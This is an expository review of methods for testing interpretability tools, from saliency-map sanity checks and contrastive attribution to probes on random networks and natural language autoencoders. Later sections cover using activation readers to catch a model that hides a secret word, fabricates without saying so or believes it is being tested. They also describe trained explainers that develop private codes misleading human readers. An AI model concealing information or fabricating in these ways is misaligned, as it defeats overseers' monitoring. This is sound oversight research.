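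A difference in average brightness is weak evidence, because it doesn't show that different pixels matter for different classes. Gu and Tresp then found more convincing evidence by scaling each map by its total, subtracting one class's map from another's and keeping the positive part. In one test they made tiny changes to a photograph of a vulture to fool the network. The subtracted map marked the vulture's head when the network still recognised it, and the wings when the network answered "kite". The ordinary guided backpropagation maps looked the same in both cases. Disturbing the pixels that the subtracted maps ranked highest also restored more correct answers than disturbing those that other methods chose. So guided backpropagation preserves some information about the class, but people can't see it in the maps as they are normally drawn.

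### An earlier test: randomise the network

The best-known test of heatmaps changes the network instead of the target. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back towards the first. Each step changes the network's output, so the maps should change too. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when the last layer was randomised. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

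These tests were influential, partly because the maps that failed them looked so good. They also settled whether a method was faulty. As Nauta and colleagues report from earlier work, people can't tell by inspection alone whether a strange map comes from a faulty method or from a network that reasons strangely.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2022) argues against using the weight test to rank methods. It shows that maps of random noise score very well because they change completely whenever anything changes. It also notes that randomising the top of a network leaves the activations below it unchanged. A channel that was strongly active will probably still have a large effect on the output, so an accurate map should still look partly the same. A method whose maps change less than another's may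 therefore be more accurate.

A study of climate models fits this objection. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify which decade a global temperature map came from. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, did well on tests of faithfulness but worse on tests of randomisation. Plain gradients and their smoothed versions showed the opposite pattern.

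Binder and colleagues' argument doesn't justify guided backpropagation, whose maps did not change at all when the output did. But it does mean the weight test is better for rejecting methods than for choosing among those that pass. The same caution applies to tests that change the target, because random noise passes many of those too.

### Random Logit

The simplest way to change the target is the Random Logit test, which Sixt and colleagues used. The tester draws one heatmap for the true class and another for a different class chosen at random, then measures how similar the two are. Lower similarity is better. The test is easy to pass because, with 1,000 classes to pick from, the random class will usually be unrelated to the true one, such as "flute" for a picture of a dog.

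The way testers average results can mislead. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) measured the similarity between maps by correlation on 1,000 images. A correlation of 1 means that two maps match, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they mark exactly the same places with opposite signs. Maps with a correlation of −1 are identical once the signs are removed, so the paper defines its score as the absolute value of the correlation for each image. But for the figures it reports, it averages the signed correlations before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative correlations cancel out.

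Their results for ResNet-50 include the standard deviations, from which we can recover the typical size of a correlation (the square root of the mean squared plus the standard deviation squared):

| Method | Reported score | Standard deviation | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.032 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.029 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SoftPullback | 0.062 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
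| PullbackAscent | 0.212 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

SoftPullback, one of their new methods, is a gradient map that softens the ReLUs' on-off decisions during the backward pass. PullbackAscent repeats this several times, changing the image slightly at each step, and uses the total change as the map. PullbackAscent looks much worse than SoftPullback by the reported score but better by the typical size of the correlation. The same reversal occurs on a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and combines information across them. There, PullbackAscent has the worse reported score (0.121, against 0.006 for SoftPullback) but the better typical correlation (0.16, against 0.35).

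Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that PullbackAscent's high score may partly come from features that classes share. They may be right, but some of the apparent problem comes from the averaging.

### Overlap of the brightest pixels

A harder test compares the heatmap for the network's answer with the heatmap for its second choice. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) ran this test on Grad-CAM and four of its variants. They sampled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and kept those the network classified correctly. For each photograph, they drew maps for the two highest-scoring classes, marked the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the share of marked pixels that the two maps had in common.

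A method passed if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that its median overlap was significantly below 50%. The test measures how far each photograph's overlap is from 50%, ranks these distances from smallest to largest, and compares the total of the ranks for photographs below 50% with the total for those above. If the median were 50% or more, the total for photographs below 50% would be unlikely to be much larger than the total for those above.

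| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| AblationCAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE (their new method) | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The five existing methods passed 10 of 20 tests, and half of those passes were on DenseNet. In nine of the ten failures, the p-value was 1, which means that the overlaps were mostly above 50%. The tenth failure, Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, had a p-value of 0.87.

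Whether a method passes on DenseNet depends on which layer the tester uses to draw the map. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolutional layer, which is the usual choice. When they moved to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed. They conclude that the convolutional layer is better for attribution because its few active channels are specific to each class. A less flattering explanation is that, in DenseNet-201, the convolutional layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels from which the network computes its scores, so a map drawn there leaves out most of what the classifier uses. Such a map may differ between classes and still explain both poorly.

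The pass mark is also lenient. Two random sets of pixels would share about 5%, so a method can pass with maps that overlap eight or nine times as much as expected by chance. Passing doesn't show that a map is any good either, since random noise would pass easily. Williamson and colleagues mention that ScoreCAM's maps are often identical or missing. If a map is blank, its "brightest" pixels are arbitrary, so a low overlap could simply result from blank maps.

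The test also leaves out every photograph that the network got wrong. Someone who wants to use heatmaps to find errors needs to know how the maps for the wrong and right answers compare on those photographs.

### When two classes share their evidence

A defender of Grad-CAM can reply that accurate maps should overlap when two classes share evidence, as pneumonia and fluid can on an X-ray. A network's top two choices are often as similar as a tiger shark and a great white shark, which share most of their visible features.

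The reply is a sound explanation of why a faithful method might fail the overlap test for two sharks, but it is less plausible for a husky and a flute. It also doesn't apply to Nie and colleagues' random network, which had no evidence for the classes to share.

Like the artificial flowers, purpose-made pictures can show whether the maps for two classes look alike because the method is faulty or because the classes share evidence. FunnyBirds is a collection of computer-generated birds built from labelled parts, such as beaks and wings. For each picture, the tester chooses two classes that the bird does not belong to, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird. The tester then draws a map for each class and checks, for each pair, whether its parts receive more attribution in the map for the class that shares them than in the other map. The target sensitivity score is the share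 of these checks that the method passes. A method whose maps change at random scores about 0.5, and one whose maps never change scores 0.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, report these scores for six methods, including their own, ERIG:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
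| IDGI | 0.958 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.873 | 0.903 | 0.856 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.780 | 0.751 | 0.659 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.491 | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| ERIG | 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.948 |

Most of these methods shift their maps in the right direction most of the time, so Grad-CAM's failures don't show that heatmaps in general ignore the target. But blur integrated gradients, which starts from a blurred image instead of a blank one, performs close to chance on all three networks. Every method does slightly worse on the vision transformer than on VGG16.

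A separate test in the same study checks whether a map ranks the bird's parts by how much removing each one lowers the score. On the vision transformer, blur integrated gradients scored slightly higher on this test than ordinary integrated gradients (0.668 against 0.650, where 0.5 means no relation), but its target sensitivity was far lower (0.533 against 0.910). Choosing between the two by the ranking test alone would therefore favor the method that barely responds to the choice of class.

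The FunnyBirds score counts only the direction of a change, so a map that moves a thousandth of its attribution to the right part gets a full score, although no reader would notice the difference. The overlap test measures the size of the change but not its direction, so it makes sense to run both. Myana and colleagues' birds are also much simpler than photographs, and a method might do worse where the evidence is less clear.

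### Removing what the rivals share

Williamson and colleagues designed CASE to mark only what sets a class apart. It begins like Grad-CAM, with the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the channels. It then looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one, averages their gradients and removes from the chosen class's gradient whatever lies in the same direction as this average:

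new gradient = g − (g · r ÷ r · r) × r

Here g is the chosen class's gradient and r is the rivals' average gradient. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Moving in the remaining direction raises the chosen class's score while leaving the rivals' average score unchanged, at least for small steps.

In the two-feature example, with A as the chosen class and B as the only rival, g is (2, 1) and r is (2, −1). Since g · r is 3 and r · r is 5, CASE subtracts 0.6 × (2, −1) from g, leaving (0.8, 1.6). Multiplying by the feature values gives (2.4, 1.6). The projection cuts the first feature's share of the attribution from 86% to 60%, but this feature is shared evidence, so its share should be zero if the question is why A beat B.

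Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none in which a class's gradient pointed the same way as its rivals', a case in which nothing would remain. Using one, five or ten rivals instead of three made little difference.

CASE was the only method to pass the overlap test on all four networks. This is not very surprising, because when the network often confuses the two top classes, CASE removes each class's direction from the other's map, so the maps differ by design. It is more informative to test whether the maps still mark places that matter to the network.

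Williamson and colleagues hid the brightest 5% of each map and recorded how far the network's confidence in its answer fell. A bigger fall suggests that the map highlighted something important.

| Network | CASE | Grad-CAM | Range of the other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 points | 19.2 | 16.9 to 20.6 |
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.3 | 11.4 to 12.5 |
| ResNet | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.4 to 14.1 |
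| VGG | 13.2 | 13.3 | 10.2 to 15.4 |

On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than two of the five. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than CASE. Williamson and colleagues say that Grad-CAM++ did too, but in their figures it has the smallest fall, 10.2 points. Overall, CASE seems to lose little or no fidelity, except perhaps on VGG.

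A comparison with hiding a random 5% would help, since hiding any part of a picture may lower confidence somewhat. A test closer to CASE's purpose would instead measure the gap in confidence between the first and second classes. If a region explains why the network ranked one shark above the other, hiding that region should shrink the gap or reverse the ranking.

### Attributing the difference between two answers

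The (0, 2) in the two-feature example came from contrastive attribution, which is simpler than CASE and explains the difference between two scores instead of one score. Gradient maps need no new method for this. The software puts a 1 on the chosen class and a −1 on the rival before it backpropagates the signal. The result is exactly the chosen class's signed map minus the rival's, because an ordinary gradient treats the two signals independently. Subtracting the maps doesn't give the same result for guided backpropagation, because that method discards negative signals.

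Gu and Tresp argue that an explanation of a network's choice should account for the difference between class scores, because the network chooses the class with the highest score. A map of one class's score shows where that score came from, but not why it is higher than the others.

Class A beat B entirely because of the second feature, but 3 of the 3.5 points by which it leads C came from the first. "Why A?" therefore has no single contrastive answer, and a heatmap should be labeled with the class used for comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the blank input from which integrated gradients starts, and the comparison class should be added to those choices.

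A contrastive map can also hide a serious fault. If a network recognises both cats and dogs by the sofa they sit on, the sofa will cancel out in the comparison, and the map will mark only features that differ, such as the ears. The plain map for "cat" would reveal the sofa. Contrastive maps are therefore needed for deciding between two answers, but anyone checking what a network relies on needs the plain map.

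In language models, candidate outputs usually share evidence. A model continuing a sentence chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of the serious candidates fit the grammar and topic equally well. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Can you stop the dog from". A plain attribution for "barking" mixes the reasons for expecting a verb, an "-ing" ending and this particular verb. Asking why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" removes the first two, since both words are verbs ending in "-ing".

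They tested the idea on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are small by current standards, using pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar, such as a subject that determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Contrastive attributions matched these words better than plain attributions did, and they also helped people predict which of two tokens the model would choose. The grammar test has the same strength as FunnyBirds, because the tester knows where the evidence for the choice ought to be. But it assumes that the model uses the same word a grammarian would. If the model gets the verb right in some other way, an accurate attribution will look wrong.

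## Testing tools that read a model's internal activity

Heatmaps link an answer to parts of the input. With other tools, researchers examine the activations that the network computes between the input and the answer. They use these tools for questions that a heatmap can't settle, such as whether a model internally represents its own claim as invented, or its current situation as a possible test. Nobody can look up the right answers to these questions, so a tool could give wrong answers for a long time before anyone noticed.

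A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that trigger each entry and name the entry after what those inputs have in common. Circuit discovery searches for a small group of a network's components that can produce a behaviour on their own. More recent activation-to-text tools describe an activation in words.

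### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, an early language model, whose weights are all random. This network has learned nothing about films or English, yet some of its activations correlate significantly (at the usual 5% level) with whether the sentence is positive, and a probe predicts the sentiment better than chance.

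The correlations are mostly luck, since anyone who runs many tests at the 5% level will get some significant results by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. The probe, by contrast, probably succeeds because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. The network's activations therefore preserve some trace of whether "wonderful" or "terrible" occurred, and the probe can learn which of these words is praise, even though the network did not compute that distinction.

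The remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value just below 0.05. When BERT was compared with 100 of them, probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment far better than random guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

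A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M, another small language model, represents where places are. The control kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe using only the word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. The random layers reduced this to 38% by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

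The paper gathers similar results for other tools. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable dictionary entries from random networks. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks and found many incompatible ones, even when the networks were random. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that methods that start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that behave like its steps can in general find an algorithm in a random network. As with the heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, someone who applied the tools only to trained networks would see none of this.

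### When several explanations fit the same network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing this control "a low bar". If a probe passes, training put some information into the activations, or at least made it easier to read, but the network may never use it. A circuit that passes may be one of several that fit equally well.

Suppose a network's input is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test whether A explains the behaviour, a researcher sets B to 0. The output still matches the input every time, so A passes. But B passes just as well, and so do A and B together. The randomised control can't distinguish A from B, because they play identical roles in the network and would get identical results. A preference for simple explanations makes things worse, since it rules out the pair, which is the only complete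 description, and still gives no reason to choose between A and B.

What does separate them is forcing a component to a value that it would not otherwise have had:

| Explanation | Prediction with nothing forced | With A forced to 1 | With B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Right | Right | Wrong when the input is 0 |
| Only B matters | Right | Wrong when the input is 0 | Right |
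| Both matter | Right | Right | Right |

When the available tests can't single out one explanation, statisticians call it non-identifiable. The paper distinguishes two sources of this problem. The first is overdetermination, as in the example, where the network contains two mechanisms that are each sufficient on their own. It mainly affects methods that switch components off or swap their values, and the remedy is a richer set of interventions, as in the table. The second is underspecification, which means that many different models fit the same data, whatever the network is actually doing. It affects probes, heatmaps and sparse autoencoders more, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations count, for instance by allowing only very simple probes.

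In the example, we knew which components to force. In a large network, the backup mechanism may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. Until researchers find those interventions, they should report that either A or B would account for what they observed, but few papers that describe circuits do this.

### How an activation becomes a sentence

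The best-known activation-to-text tool is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

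An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never met an activation in place of a word. The developers therefore first train both models on pairs of activations and summaries, where another language model has summarised the text leading up to each activation. Then the main training begins. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of one activation, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and each description earns a reward according to how close its vector comes to the original:

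reward = −(distance between the original and the reconstruction)²

Training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce high-reward descriptions and also improves the reconstructor. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries. Developers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Training on the summaries alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gives 0.6 to 0.8.

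An activation oracle is a version of the model under study that developers have trained to answer questions about activations. They train it on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said. The user chooses what to ask an oracle, whereas an NLA only describes the activation. The logit lens is the simplest of these tools and needs no training. It treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would then be most likely to produce.

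### Why good reconstruction allows false descriptions

Suppose a user asks a model about trademarks, and the verbaliser writes that the user wants help with copyright. The reconstructor will probably produce a vector typical of legal questions, which is close enough to the original activation to earn most of the available reward. Writing "trademark" might earn a little more. But training compares the reconstruction with only one activation. It doesn't test whether the description would let a reader choose between the trademark and copyright explanations, so it doesn't specifically reward the verbaliser for ruling out an explanation that is nearly right.

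Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves report that, for a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions, and that his name still points the reconstructor to the right dynasty. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that its descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, and took this mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

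Šekrst and Geld prefer intervention as the standard for testing an explanation. Earlier researchers traced how a model found the capital of the state containing Dallas and saw a feature for Texas become active before the model answered "Austin". They then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this test could have shown it.

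Some NLA descriptions have passed the same kind of test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the NLA's description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, the model dropped "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This is good evidence for that description, but it doesn't show that other descriptions are right.

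In Denamganaï's paper, the objection becomes a short proof. Suppose that the verbaliser swaps two words throughout its descriptions, writing "copyright" wherever it would have written "trademark" and the reverse, and that the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Every reconstruction is exactly the same as before, and so is every reconstruction score. A human reader, however, now gets the wrong account every time. The same holds for any reversible rewriting of the descriptions. If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and s the rewriting, then

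R(s⁻¹(s(V(activation)))) = R(V(activation))

No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a person who reads the descriptions will learn anything true.

The proof shows what could happen, and the initial summaries and the penalty on style are meant to prevent it. Experiments are needed to tell whether they do. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth is known, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently develop private codes, in which the reconstruction relies on false wording. In another study that Denamganaï describes, Zhang and Turner began training an NLA with implausible descriptions instead of sensible summaries. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the standard version, but an AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

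Denamganaï tested an NLA that its developers had released for Qwen2.5-7B and found little sign that its descriptions used a private code. When an outside model paraphrased the descriptions, the typical reconstruction moved only 2% of the way towards the reconstruction from an unrelated description. Shuffling the words moved it 15%. So this reconstructor treats the descriptions as something close to plain English, although about one paraphrase in twenty seriously damaged the reconstruction for no visible reason.

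### Lineups of true and false accounts

An NLA's explanations could be in plain English and still not help readers learn what is true. To test this, Denamganaï took 96 conversations between users and AI models and extracted one activation of Qwen2.5-7B from the end of each. A language model wrote short accounts of each conversation's topic, its genre, the user's actions and the assistant's actions. It then wrote up to eight rivals to each account by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "reality-shifting adventure" with "time-traveling adventure". Automatic checks removed rivals that read unnaturally or whose new words all appeared in the conversation.

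Readers then ranked the accounts using different evidence. One reader, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, used either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. Another, the NLA's own reconstructor, turned each account into a vector and compared it with either the description's vector or the activation. In an easier version of the test, the false options were true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only had to identify which conversation the evidence came from.

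The scores below are gains over the shuffled-evidence floor, the same reader's score with evidence from the wrong conversation. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account so that a reader can't identify the true account by its wording.

| Reader | Evidence | Recognising the conversation | True account against false ones | The same, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Conversation | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
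| AI judge | NLA description | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor | NLA description | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor | NLA description | 63.6% | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen's reconstructor | Activation | 60.2% | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

These readers gained 58 to 74% from the description or the activation when they only had to recognise the conversation. When they had to tell a true account of the conversation from a false one, the AI judge's gain fell to 12%. In raw terms, it ranked the true account above 61.5% of the false ones when given the right description, and above 56.3% when given a description of another conversation. The other readers seem to do slightly better, but their gains are no longer distinguishable from zero once the true account is paraphrased. A small model that only checks whether one text implies another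 gained nothing significant from the descriptions, even when it only had to recognise the conversation. When it read the conversation itself, it gained 63% at telling true accounts from false ones.

A private code can't explain the failure for Qwen, because the reconstructor from a different NLA, for Google's Gemma-3-12B, did about as well as Qwen's own. Gemma's NLA gave somewhat better results: the AI judge gained 26% from its descriptions and 25% from paraphrases of them. The judge gained 19% from Gemma's activation oracle at the layer that the NLA reads, 8% from the oracle at another layer, and at most 7% from the logit lens. The oracle was at a disadvantage, though, because Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text". Answering questions about the competing accounts would have been closer to what its developers trained it to do.

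One could object that the test is unfair because nobody needs an NLA to find out what a conversation was about. Denamganaï replies that these are the easy cases, because the conversation itself shows the right answer. If a tool fails on them, we have no reason to trust it about a model's plans. The reply is only partly convincing. He read one activation at the very end of the conversation, when the model had finished its answer and perhaps no longer needed to keep track of which kind of adventure the user wanted. The linear probe's poor results fit this explanation, since a general-purpose probe could not find much of the detail in the activation either. The verbaliser may have left out the detail, or the activation may not have contained it.

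### Did the hint change the answer?

Denamganaï's experiment with hints avoids both problems. The conversation alone doesn't show whether a hint caused the model's answer, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. The experimenter can find out by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe that he trained for this one question could show whether the activation contained the information.

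Just before Qwen gave its answer, the probe distinguished cases in which the hint had changed the answer from cases in which it had not. It scored 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma, the scores were 0.87 and 0.76. To check that the probe wasn't simply detecting wrong answers, Denamganaï also tested it on questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint. It scored 0.84, though on only 14 questions. These scores may be a little too high because he chose the best of nine positions in the text at which to read Qwen's activation.

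None of the 465 NLA descriptions of Qwen's activations at that point, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was coming. No reader of the descriptions gained more than about 8% at judging whether the hint had mattered. For Qwen, the AI judge did better with the prompt alone, gaining 17% when all the hints pointed to wrong answers, perhaps because it could guess which hints would sway a model. The logit lens and the activation oracle helped no more than the NLAs did.

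Reading the activation elsewhere in the text doesn't obviously help. Descriptions of the activation at the end of the hint mentioned what the hint contained, but they did so equally for hints that changed the answer and hints that didn't.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they checked whether it would have been right without the square. An AI judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the error. The judge's score rose during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither further training nor any of their improvements to the method raised it further.

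They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and note that activation-based tools added nothing beyond the transcript in CHIVE, a test of predictions about edited prompts. Denamganaï's probe shows that this can't be the whole explanation, at least for his two models. Bazzani and Mossing took their activation at the square, and Denamganaï's probe also found very little at the hint. The information seems to appear only when the model is about to answer, so part of the problem may be that people read the wrong activation.

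Failing to mention the hint also counts less against a general description than missing it would count against the probe. Denamganaï trained the probe on labelled examples of this one distinction, while the verbaliser has about a paragraph to describe everything in an activation. A probe is probably the better choice for someone who already knows what to look for. An NLA is appealing because it might reveal something nobody thought to look for, but if its description omits a hint, or anything else, that is no evidence that the omitted information played no part.

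### What the descriptions do tell a reader

NLA descriptions become more informative with training. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *natural language autoencoders*, calls the early ones "not insightful" and reports that they improve along with the reconstructions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the improvement with a control. An AI judge answers a question about a text, such as who lent whom a book, from the description alone, then answers the same question from a description of a nearly identical text in which the borrower and lender switch roles.

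Before the main training, the judge gave the correct answer roughly two to three times as much probability with the right description as with the near miss. A few hundred training steps later, it gave three to eleven times as much. These ratios are more encouraging than the lineup results, but they overstate how much the right description helps compared with no description, because part of each ratio comes from the near miss misleading the judge.

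The same training also causes the descriptions to include many made-up details. Lek and colleagues split the descriptions from four released NLAs into individual claims and checked each against the source text. The table also shows how often a judge given only the description could answer simple questions about the text, and how often it could pick the real continuation from ten options.

| Model | Simple questions right | Continuation right | Claims contradicted or without support |
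|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives three different names, all wrong, but a reader would still correctly infer that the text has just given someone's real name. A description can therefore be mostly false and still win the continuation test almost every time. Some claims that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. For example, the rabbit in the rhyme was not yet in the text, so a check against the text would count it as an invention.

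When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. This shows that developers can't rely on more training to eliminate unsupported claims, but it doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes them, because any two things that grow during training will correlate. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar pattern. Results on all of their tests improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when the writer of a passage had lived.

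The strongest evidence that these tools are useful comes from facts the reader can't get more easily from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the writer's text. The descriptions can't contain more information about the writer than the text does, but they can make that information easier for a weak reader to use. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so the result of the transcript control depends on the reader.

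Secrets in a model's weights make a cleaner test because the prompt doesn't contain them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word.

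Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to measuring a likelihood ratio. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool, kept the cases in which it made up the missing information without saying so, and checked whether NLA descriptions indicated a fabrication. About 1% of descriptions did so for transcripts without any fabrication. If even 10% did so for real fabrications, such a description would have a likelihood ratio of 10. This is the right kind of measurement, although the results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the tool.

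Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar comparison for a subtler claim, that a model believes it is being tested. NLA descriptions mention this belief more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often when the tests look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference, but point out that it could be registering artificial-looking prompts without involving any belief about tests. Both explanations predict the same result, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

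Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as leads. They pay more attention to themes than to details, and give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers. Anyone could check this faulty data directly, even if some details in the descriptions were wrong.

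### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly identifies it as horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the reconstructor must output a single direction. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so its best guess is no better than before and the description earns no extra reward.

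Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, which it uses to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right and the noise has pushed the copy halfway towards up. Without the description, the best guess lies between the two. If the description is "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out up and move its guess to the right, so the description is now rewarded for what it rules out. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, while unsupported claims increased less and the writing had fewer defects.

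Flow-NLA rewards a description for ruling out other activations, not for ruling out false accounts of the same activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording. The relabelling argument also applies, because if the descriptions swapped "trademark" and "copyright" and the reconstructor swapped them back, it would remove noise just as effectively.

Bazzani and Mossing used a more direct method, in which an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, apparently because they became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA invented a club at Loyola Chicago and a student group from Berkeley. The version trained with the judge described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or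 cultural participation", which is true but would fit many other notices. Using the judge only for 50 final rounds, after the usual 500, made the claims more accurate without making them nearly as vague.

Denamganaï proposes training on lineups directly, rewarding a description when it helps a reader rank the true account above close rivals. A vague description would get no reward, because it fits the rivals too. Training examples would be easy to produce for facts about a conversation, but for a model's plans and intentions, someone would first have to know which account was true. He suggests creating the internal state on purpose, for instance by adding a known direction to the activations while leaving the text unchanged, so that a reader of the text alone could do no better than chance.

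## Testing written reasoning

Reading a model's activations takes special tools and access to the network, but anyone can read a chain of thought. Many researchers assume it shows how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought. GPT-4o classified 21.7% of them, and 40% of the medical papers, as basing a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

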